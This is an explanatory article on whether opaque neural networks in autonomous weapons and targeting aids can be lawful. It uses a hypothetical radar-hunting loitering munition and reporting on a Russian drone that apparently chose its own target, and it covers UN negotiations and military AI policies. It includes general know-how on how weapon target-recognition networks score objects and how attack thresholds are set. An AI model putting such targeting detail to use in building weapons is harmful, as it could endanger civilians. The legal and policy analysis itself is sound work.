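# Explainability and Opacity of Neural Networks as a Test for Permissible Weapons

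## Why a target-recognition network is hard to explain

A target-recognition network is a neural network that takes in a sensor image and returns a score for each kind of object it can recognise. A neural network is a program that computes its output from millions of stored numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples rather than by writing rules. Armed forces build target-recognition networks into autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and into targeting aids, which recommend or mark targets for a person who decides whether to attack. Engineers can measure how often a network is right on a set of test images, but they usually cannot say why it scored one vehicle as a target and the vehicle beside it as a lorry. A system is called opaque when people cannot tell why it produced a given output,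 even with full access to it.

May a force use a weapon whose target choices nobody can explain? William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, put a version of this question first in a list of ten in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asked whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning able to separate military from civilian targets as the law of war requires. He did not settle the question, though he thought states would probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. The campaign group Article 36 goes further in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, arguing for a legal requirement that would rule out some kinds of system. What the group wants is usually called explainability, the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's outputs in a form that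 a particular person can use. The definition specifies a particular person because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be no use to a pilot.

### A munition that hunts radars

The example throughout is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a camera and a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its targets are mobile air-defence radars, the truck-mounted antennas that guide missiles against aircraft. Radar crews move often, so a weapon programmed with fixed coordinates would tend to arrive after the radar had left. Instead, an operator draws a search area on a map and launches the munition, and an onboard neural network then searches the camera images for radars.

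The munition comes in two versions with the same airframe, camera and network. The autonomous version attacks any object that its network scores highly enough as a radar. The advisory version sends the picture back with a box around the object and a score, and an operator decides whether to attack.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of an opaque system. In the first, security services use it to flag possible threats, and because it is opaque, it sometimes flags things its users could not have predicted. A person still chooses the next step and could stop the error there, but only with some reason to doubt what the system flagged. In the second, the system has authority to engage, and the same error becomes a mistaken attack. Boothby asks whether a human decision that relies on an unexplainable output is itself tainted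 by it.

The parts of this weapon already exist. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that recognition software on Ukrainian drones once worked at about 300 metres. It now averages 1 kilometre in combat and reaches 2 kilometres in good conditions. The software needs constant updates with new battlefield data, so a drone's weights may differ from one month to the next. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported that a Swedish drone went beyond recognition in 2026 when it selected and bombed its own target, though it relied on a map that a human had drawn.

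### From pixels to an attack

Suppose the munition's software crops a patch of 200 by 200 pixels from a camera frame. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's entire input is 120,000 numbers, with no words such as "antenna" and no description of what radars are for.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units, and each unit does the same simple sum:

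output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are the weights, and b is one more learned number. The unit multiplies each x by its weight, adds the results and b together, and replaces a negative total with zero. Units in the first layer take in small patches of pixels, and many of them come to respond to edges or changes of colour. Units in each later layer take in the outputs of earlier units, so they respond to combinations of the patterns those units detect.

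The network's ability to recognise targets lies in its weights, which no engineer chooses one by one. Training starts with random weights. The training software runs a labelled picture through the network, measures how far the output is from the right label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over thousands of pictures. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a machine-learning system derives its own rules from patterns in data instead of following step-by-step rules written by a person, as traditional software does. This helps it cope with situations nobody planned for, but also means nobody can fully predict what it will do.

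The last layer produces one raw score per class. Say the munition's network has four classes and gives radar 4.0, lorry 1.5, crane 0.5 and background 0. A standard formula, called softmax, turns these into shares that add up to one:

radar score = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.5 + e^0.5 + e^0) ≈ 54.6 / 61.7 ≈ 0.88

The score of 0.88 is the "radar" class's share of a total divided among four classes that the engineers picked in advance. It can be read as an 88 per cent chance that the object is a radar only if testers have checked that objects with that score turn out to be radars about 88 per cent of the time. A civilian weather radar on a trailer has no class of its own, but the formula still divides the full total among the four classes, and a good part of it may go to "radar".

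The final score must then pass a threshold, which the developers have set at 0.85, and this object's score does. If the raw radar score had been 3.5 instead of 4.0, the final score would have been about 0.82 and the munition would have flown on. A shadow across the antenna might cause that difference. With a lower threshold, the munition would find more real radars but also hit more things that are not radars.

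In the autonomous version, the software then checks that the object is inside the operator's search area and that the score has stayed above the threshold for, say, ten frames in a row. If both are true, the munition dives. In the advisory version, the box and the 0.88 score appear on the operator's screen.

An engineer can explain most of this chain, including why the search area has its borders, why the threshold is 0.85 and why the software waits for ten frames. Only the part between the pixels and the raw scores is opaque.

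### What the weights leave out

Suppose a manufacturer gives a government lawyer all 25 million of the network's weights, the code and the camera frame. The lawyer's staff can then recompute the 0.88 score exactly by repeating the few billion multiplications the network performs on each image. This gives them a complete and accurate account of where the score came from, but they still can't tell from a list of billions of products and sums whether the munition responded to the antenna.

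A target-recognition network is hard to explain partly because no weight stands for anything by itself. The same weight helps score radars, lorries and cranes. Its contribution depends on the other weights and on the image, because a unit that outputs zero for one image may be active for the next. So nobody can label some weights as the ones for the antenna and others as the ones for the wheels.

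The network also may not rely on an antenna. Training adjusts the weights to use any feature that helps separate the labelled pictures. If most of the photographs of radars show bare, flattened ground where the crews had parked, the network can lower its error by using the ground, and training will push it to do so. A feature that accompanies the target in the training data but is not part of it is called a spurious cue, and researchers have found such cues in both photographs and radar images. A munition relying on this one would score well on similar photographs but might attack a building site, where the ground is also bare and flat.

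An older kind of weapon, a missile that homes in on radar transmissions, is easier to explain. Its software measures a signal's frequency and pulse rate and compares them with a stored library. If someone asks why the missile went for a particular emitter, the answer is that the signal matched a particular entry. An officer can understand that answer, disagree with it, and have the entry removed. The munition's weights contain no comparable entry that an officer could understand, dispute, or remove. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, observes that even the programmers of a machine-learning system often can't know why it reached its result.

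Access to a network's weights does not by itself give a person a usable reason for its output. Researchers can experiment on the network, for instance by covering part of the picture and recomputing the score, and they have developed many methods for producing explanations. But someone still has to construct each explanation and then show that it describes what the network actually computed.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

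People who complain about "black boxes" often mean different things. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three forms of opacity in software that sorts and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Or the opacity may come from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Burrell was writing about civilian systems, but these categories also fit weapons fairly well.

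A case from the war in Ukraine shows how much investigators can learn when a weapon's software is not kept secret. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. By Kramer's account, which rests on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, operators had sent the drone towards the station, and once close it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. The small Nvidia computer on board was not encrypted, so investigators could look at the stored terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and at code that revealed the types of target it had learned to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, lists the other evidence for autonomy: the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen flying together was sending radio signals.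 The evidence comes almost entirely from one side of the war, and Meduza notes that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

If the account is right, the missing encryption removed the secrecy but did not make the network any less complex. A list of target types shows what the network can output, but not why it would score a particular patch of a picture as a propane tank.

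The drone in this case had propane tanks at petrol stations among its targets. These are, on the face of it, civilian objects, and one can object to a weapon that hunts for them without any theory of neural networks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the target. As far as anyone knows, a strange score from the network did not cause the deaths. The first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type therefore appear to involve an unlawful choice of target and a steering failure, and a rule about explainability would have addressed neither.

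The remedy for secrecy is disclosure. For weapons, this will seldom mean publishing the files, because a force has good reason to hide from its enemy what its munition can and cannot recognise, but it can mean opening them to a cleared reviewer or an investigator. Where people lack expertise, training can supply it. An operator who mistakes a score of 0.88 for a probability can learn in an afternoon that it isn't one, and a lawyer can learn which questions to ask the developers.

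Neither disclosure nor expertise removes the opacity that comes from complexity. Even with access to every file, the manufacturer's best engineer is in much the same position as the lawyer's staff with their century of multiplication. Linking systems together probably makes the problem worse. If a second network uses satellite pictures to direct the munition to a search area, an explanation of the attack has to cover both networks. People disagree about how permanent this opacity is. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that, given current methods of building advanced systems, many existing ones may never be capable of transparency. Boothby expects progress to make them less opaque over time, but concedes that it is unclear how much has been made so far. Either way, a rule that only requires manufacturers to open their files would leave the munition as opaque as before.

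### Explaining, predicting and tracing

Explainability also gets confused with related properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI from a Canadian policy institute, notes that calls for "transparency" can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. In *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study by Arthur Holland Michel, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) likewise found that there was still significant ambiguity about what it means for a military AI system to be "predictable" or "understandable".

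Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and what it received, computed and did. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A neural network in a sealed camera unit could sort bolts on a factory belt, always under the same lamp, and keep no records. After a month the staff would know exactly which bolts it will reject, so it would be predictable, but nobody could explain a rejection or reconstruct one from the week before.

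A guard robot can be explainable without being predictable or open to later review. Suppose it draws a random number at each corner and turns left if the number is even, so that burglars cannot learn its route. It shows the number on a screen and then erases it. Anyone watching can fully explain each turn, but nobody can predict the next one or establish an hour later what happened.

If an autonomous munition with a good recorder is sent to a landscape unlike any in its training pictures, its behavior is traceable only in the sense that investigators can replay every frame and every score afterwards. They could not have predicted what it would attack, and they cannot tell from the replay why it attacked what it did.

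Much of the argument about opaque weapons depends on how explainability relates to predictability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* claims that an opaque system is always at least partly unpredictable to the people using it. The bolt sorter suggests that this claim is too strong for a narrow, unchanging task. It is much more plausible for a battlefield, because people know an unexplained system only from watching it, and they have watched it only in some conditions. UNIDIR (2021) warned that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. If people knew why a system behaves as it does, that knowledge might apply in a new landscape where its track record does not. For example, someone who knew that the munition responds to the antenna could make a fair guess about how it will behave in snow.

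### The legal duties

Four duties in the law of armed conflict come up again and again in what follows, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out all of them. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former; the Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike both without distinction. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. Legal review, under Article 36 of the Protocol, obliges each state party to examine whether a new weapon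 could be used lawfully. (*Warfare* (2026) adds military necessity to the principles that a lawful autonomous weapon must respect.)

The munition's score is relevant to only part of this. At best, a score of 0.88 is evidence that the object is a radar, which helps with distinction and with verifying the target. The network has no class for nearby civilians and does not assess military advantage, so for the autonomous version a person has to judge proportionality before launch, for every place in the search area where a radar might appear. The reviewer's task is narrower in one respect because, as Boothby explains, a review covers the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. A munition approved for use over open desert would need new legal advice before anyone used it over a town. None of the four duties explicitly requires an explanation, so anyone who wants to prohibit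 the munition because it is opaque has to show that the existing duties implicitly require one, or propose a new rule that does.

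## What laws, policies and proposals ask for

No treaty in force makes explainability a condition for using a weapon. When states met in Geneva in September 2026 to negotiate a text on autonomous weapons, the British delegation said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. A delegation from Utrecht University, which wanted to keep the ideas behind these words, conceded that the law of war does not separately require predictability. Both statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

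Additional Protocol I comes closest to requiring explainability in its rule on indiscriminate attacks, which covers any means of combat whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The Utrecht delegation argued that this body of law assumes predictability, because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians or take precautions against it. That seems right, but it does not show that explainability is required, since a commander may know from long experience what a radar-hunting munition will strike without knowing why.

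Demands for explanation come from proposals, from a UN text that is not a treaty, and from the policies of armed forces. They differ in what people must be able to explain, who must understand the explanation, and what happens to a weapon that does not meet the demand.

### A ban on effects that nobody can explain

The best-known proposal for a ban comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" (reprinted in ICRC 2022). Its main reason was that unpredictable weapons have indiscriminate effects. The ban would apply whether the problem came from a weapon's design or from its use, so a force might lawfully send a munition over a desert but break the rule by sending the same one over a town.

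Under this wording, people must be able to explain an effect, such as a burning truck. The wording does not specify which people. On a generous reading, it is enough to say that the munition hit the truck because its network gave the truck a radar score above 0.85. On a strict reading, people must also be able to explain why the network gave the truck that score.

In a position paper of December 2025, the ICRC calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained" (ICRC, 2026). The word "functioning" is new in the ICRC's wording, and it makes the generous reading much harder to defend, because the munition's functioning includes how the network turns pixels into a score.

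The change from "and" to "or" may instead narrow the ban. Read literally, the 2021 wording would ban a weapon that fails any one of three tests. The "or" wording, "cannot be understood, predicted or explained", would normally describe only a weapon that fails all three, so a munition that its users could predict but not explain would fall outside the ban. The ICRC probably did not intend this, but anyone who turns the sentence into a treaty article will have to choose a reading and define "sufficiently", which neither version does.

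The ICRC and the campaign group Article 36, which has proposed a requirement of explicability, can recommend rules but cannot make them. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a response to the ICRC's 2021 position, cited a UN panel's report on loitering munitions in Libya as a sign that weapons in urgent need of regulation were already coming into use. The panel had described munitions programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The worry there is the absence of a person, which would remain even if engineers could explain every choice the munitions made.

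### How explainability entered the UN text

States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks back to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's 2023 mandate from the parties, which was to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording allowed a state to take part without accepting that the result should be a treaty.

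The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft and revised it between rounds of talks. The word "explainable" does not appear in the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), though four of its provisions come near the idea:

- It prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.
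- States should ensure that the people responsible for using such a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- States should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, by testing it and by training commanders and operators.
- States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

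Only the first of these is a prohibition. A force could satisfy all four with the autonomous version of the munition without ever explaining a score. It would set a small search area and a time limit, allow one attack, test the munition in realistic conditions and teach its operators where it tends to fail.

*Box IV* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots to the group's March session, tied understanding a weapon's effects to the weapon's predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The campaign also wanted the duties in that part of the draft to become legally binding, so it proposed deleting a phrase that set them apart from states' "legal obligations".

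By July, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the "operation and functioning" of lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC linked this paragraph to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, by then paragraph 32. It argued that together the two paragraphs put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that reading, states that accept paragraph 39(c) are only spelling out a duty they already have, though several states disagreed.

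### Objections in September

Delegations debated the clause, paragraph 40(c) of that day's draft, on 2 September 2026, two days before the group's mandate expired. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama defended it, and Spain called predictable, explainable and traceable systems a cornerstone of compliance with the law. Ukraine described the clause as common sense but mentioned only predictability and reliability, not explainability or traceability.

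The objections in that part of the debate were about law and wording, and nobody argued that a force should be free to use weapons it cannot explain. According to the Utrecht delegation, some states had suggested that the four concepts do not relate to existing obligations, and others had complained that their meaning was uncertain. The delegation rejected the first objection and accepted the second.

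Several states asked how much predictability or explainability would be enough. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising this question about predictability and reliability. France proposed inserting "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported the idea. Australia gave the fullest reason, saying that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and to keep the weapon's functioning and effects within the law. This reason at least ties the amount of explanation to a purpose, which the adverb alone does not. A separate United Nations transcript records a related argument over whether to keep the word "anticipated" elsewhere in the text, in which another delegation said that the legal standard is forward-looking and "not of perfect prediction".

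Britain wanted "sufficiently" added before "predictable". It also proposed that the rest of the clause focus on making a system's performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Although Britain was among the states asking for a qualifier, its version is in one respect the most demanding in the debate, because it covers a system's outputs, whereas Peru had spoken of explaining a weapon's effects. One output of the munition is the score of 0.88 for one patch of one camera frame, and an engineer or commander would have to be able to explain how the munition produced it.

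The British delegation also wanted to drop "traceable". It explained that in technical usage the word does not usually mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Its meaning can include reconstructing the logic behind a system's outputs, which Britain considered close enough to explainability that one word could cover both. Dropping "traceable" would be a mistake, because it would remove a requirement that manufacturers can already meet with a good recorder and leave explainability, which they struggle to provide.

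The Utrecht delegation, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, preferred to spread the substance of the four words across the text, so that it would remain there even if states could not agree on the clause. For traceability, it suggested a sentence on keeping operational logs so that states could review how a weapon had functioned. It thought the draft already covered explainability, because the draft required states to make sure that people understood a weapon's expected use, anticipated effects, capabilities and limitations. But most people use explainability to mean more than this general understanding, including knowing why a weapon acted as it did in a particular case. An operator can know that a munition often mistakes cranes for radars at dusk without knowing why it made that mistake on a given occasion.

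In den Bosch presented a revised draft the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph, now numbered 39 again, as agreed terms of the law of war or as having a shared interpretation. A large number of other delegations attached great importance to them, so he kept the paragraph and added wording on what the concepts meant and required in this context. He also changed the wording so that states would have to ensure that something can be understood, rather than that people understand it, which he said was difficult to ensure. A state can meet the new version by supplying test results, manuals and training, whereas the old version would have made it answer for what an operator actually understood.

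The same revision removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, which Austria and Brazil regretted. In the December draft, the corresponding provision committed states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer lethal autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Without the paragraph, the text would no longer commit states not to build a munition whose effects nobody can anticipate, although using one would be unlawful.

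### An agreed text without legal force

Another United Nations transcript records in den Bosch telling the committee preparing the CCW's review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says all 128 parties to the convention reached agreement during the night.

The report is an agreement on what a future instrument might contain. In the last days of the session, France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal added that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. A government that deploys an unexplainable munition will not breach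 the report, although it may breach the older law that the report restates.

The report also covers only some of the systems that use target-recognition networks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, quotes the report's definition, which includes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. This definition includes the autonomous version of the munition but, on its face, not the advisory version, in which an operator decides on each attack, even though both versions carry the same network.

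Sari finds the boundary less clear. He argues that the definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so it might cover a sensor or analysis software simply because either could feed into a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. The munition's makers might face the same argument if the two versions differed only in a software setting.

Supporters of a treaty accepted the report as a starting point. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that it did not fully reflect the progress states had made but gave them enough to begin negotiating a new law. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the group's elements as a basis for negotiations by early September, up from the 42 Brazil had spoken for a year earlier. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument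 in 2027, with two added provisions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by their nature, which the ICRC says include military radars. The munition would pass that test without anyone explaining its network, while the Russian drone that seems to have been hunting for propane tanks would fail it.

At the review conference, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) adds that experts have two years to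 draw up the rules and that governments left open whether they will be binding. The dispute over "explainable" will probably resume during that drafting, with the September report as the starting text.

### What armed forces require of themselves

Some governments that hesitate over a treaty already have policies with similar language. These policies apply only within one ministry or alliance, and the government that issued them can change them on its own.

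The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it is developed and how it is operated. It also requires "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. It does not use the word "explainable" or require anyone to explain individual outputs. An engineer could comply by knowing how a munition's neural network was trained and on which photographs.

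The January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, goes further. It requires weapons to have appropriate technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by relevant personnel, in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended attack. The weapon's interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators. These requirements govern the weapon's design, and the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much explanation each weapon needs.

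Under the directive, senior officials can refuse a weapon. They must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and they check whether the design meets the directive's requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The advisory munition would normally be exempt from review because a weapon that only engages targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous. The directive's design requirements would still apply to it.

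NATO's AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, includes a principle called "Explainability and Traceability". It commits members to making AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and validation by NATO or national authorities. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand the applications. NATO revised the strategy in 2024 and kept its principles, which set no penalty for members that ignore them.

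Britain's defence AI policy of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, includes a principle called "understanding", which requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, turned this and the ministry's other principles into instructions for its teams. Britain's proposal in Geneva closely follows its domestic policy, including the focus on outputs and on the people who make the decisions.

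In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, through which other governments can endorse much of the American approach. States that endorse the declaration, which is not legally binding, agree that relevant defence personnel should be able to examine and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI. They also agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their capabilities and limitations.

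### Bans, conditions, design duties and principles

The table sorts the texts into bans, conditions of use, design duties and statements of principle, though some fit imperfectly. A ban prohibits a weapon in all circumstances, while a condition of use allows the weapon but forbids particular attacks. A design duty requires developers to build certain features into the weapon. A statement of principle commits a government to an aim but sets no consequence for failure. The ICRC's proposal is one of the texts that fit imperfectly, because it also covers the use of otherwise acceptable weapons in the wrong place.

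| Text | What people must explain or understand | Who must understand it | If the weapon fails | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Effects | Not specified | Prohibited, if states adopt the proposal | Ban |
| ICRC, December 2025 | Functioning and effects | Not specified | Prohibited, if states adopt the proposal | Ban |
| UN draft, rule on anticipated effects | Effects, which someone must anticipate and limit | Not specified in the prohibition | No use in those circumstances | Condition of use |
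| UN draft of July 2026, paragraph 39(c) | Operation and functioning | Disputed in September | No ban attached | Design duty |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Technologies, data sources and the interface | Relevant personnel and trained operators | Senior officials can refuse approval | Design duty |
| British policy, 2022, with JSP 936 | Systems and their outputs | Relevant individuals | A matter for the ministry | Principle, then design duty |
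| US ethical principles, 2020 | Technology, development and operation | Relevant personnel | Nothing stated | Principle |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | AI applications | Not specified | Nothing stated | Principle |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data, design and documentation | Relevant defence personnel | Nothing stated | Principle |

The rule on anticipated effects has the strongest legal basis of anything in the table because it closely follows Additional Protocol I, but it does not mention explanation. Only the ICRC's texts would prohibit a weapon for lack of an explanation, and they are proposals, as is the explicability requirement from the advocacy group Article 36.

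The autonomous version of the munition would probably satisfy the rule on anticipated effects if it were used over an empty desert, with a small search area and a good test record. The same munition might fall under the ICRC's 2025 ban, depending on how a court read "or" and "sufficiently". Under the American directive, approval would depend on whether senior officials found the network explainable enough for a weapon of its kind, unless the Deputy Secretary waived their review because of urgent military need.

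The proposals for new international law largely do not cover the advisory version, because they concern autonomous weapons, even though this is the version in which an operator has to decide whether to believe the score. The British, NATO and American principles do cover it, because they concern military AI in general.

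## What a legal reviewer needs to know before approval

A party to Additional Protocol I must already review the munition under Article 36 to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances", whatever happens to the word "explainable" in Geneva. The duty begins when the state first studies the weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption, but the article sets no procedure. Few states seem to comply. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts over 170 parties to the Protocol and cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. States that conduct reviews usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how rigorous a review was.

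Suppose a government wants to buy the radar-hunting munition and asks one of its lawyers to review it. The lawyer cannot simply adopt the legal opinion of the manufacturer or of an ally that already uses the weapon, because each state has to decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful. The network's opacity complicates some stages of this review far more than others.

### What the weapon is and what it is for

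The lawyer first decides what counts as part of the weapon. According to Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor installed as a critical component. By that reasoning, the munition's camera, its network and its threshold of 0.85 are as much parts of the weapon as the warhead is.

The lawyer then has to establish how the force will use the weapon. Reviewers generally examine a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, as Boulanin (2015) explains in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For an artillery shell, the design and the range tables supply most of what a reviewer needs at this stage. The brochure for a munition that identifies targets with a neural network may list air-defence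 radars as its targets, but nobody can tell from the network's weights what its "radar" class has come to include.

Documents on the training data can fill part of this gap. They can show which objects the annotators labelled as radars, whether the pictures included civilian weather radars, and where and in what season the pictures were taken. The lawyer can then write down an intended use that the evidence might support: attacks on truck-mounted air-defence radars in open desert, by day, within a search area of at most 20 square kilometres.

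### Targeting aids

The advisory version of the munition has a warhead, so it needs a review as much as the autonomous version does. The case is harder when the same network runs on a laptop and marks possible radars in satellite pictures for staff officers, who then order an air strike.

Article 36 covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. Lawyers commonly define a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Boulanin concluded that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information that a force uses in targeting. Buchan applies this test to three Israeli systems: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. He considers all three to be means of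 warfare even though people make the final decisions. Buchan reports that Klaudia Klonowska, who wrote about the review of such decision-support systems in 2020, argues that they are at least methods of warfare and that this is enough to require a review.

Not every state reads the duty so broadly. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of policy, examines only weapons and weapon systems, so the laptop version might reach its users without a legal review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn against focusing too much on these definitions. They favour the lawyer Damian Copeland's functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates anything the system does. Marking objects for attack clearly qualifies. This approach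 seems more sensible, since a network that mistakes cranes for radars will do so on a laptop too.

### Which rules apply

Boulanin divides the legal assessment into three steps. The lawyer first looks for a rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon, such as the rule on blinding lasers. There is none on neural networks or loitering munitions. The lawyer then checks the weapon against the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, on indiscriminate weapons, and on weapons that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If no treaty or customary rule is relevant, the lawyer turns to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can fail a review on that clause alone, and Buchan thinks it only guides the interpretation of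 other rules.

Most of the legal review does not involve the network. Whether the munition causes unnecessary suffering, for instance, depends on the warhead. But Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that when a force uses an AI system in targeting, the review must also cover the law of targeting, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. Commanders normally carry out those duties at the time of an attack. In the autonomous version, the network does part of the verifying, so the lawyer has to consider whether a commander who launches the munition could still meet those duties.

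### Opacity and the ban on indiscriminate weapons

The only general prohibition that the network might cause the munition to violate is the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The reviewer needs to know whether a weapon violates that ban simply because nobody knows why it picks its targets, or only if nobody can direct it and limit its effects.

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, come closest to the first answer. They summarise the law as treating a weapon as indiscriminate if it cannot distinguish military from civilian targets, if an attacker cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can control its effects. To rule out all three, its operators must be able to predict its behaviour with high accuracy. Drawing on earlier writers, they hold that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Testers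 cannot list every situation in which an opaque network might fail, and a battlefield can look very different from the training pictures, so it is hard to guarantee that the network is safe enough. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that one could argue that no state can lawfully use a fully opaque system.

Proponents of an explainability test concede that no rule explicitly prohibits opaque AI, and the wording of the ban on indiscriminate weapons counts against them because it does not mention reasons. One of their own examples also counts against the test. In 2007 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. It would still have been indiscriminate if engineers had fully explained its inaccuracy. Conversely, a munition that cannot be explained could conceivably be lawful,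 because it can still be predictable.

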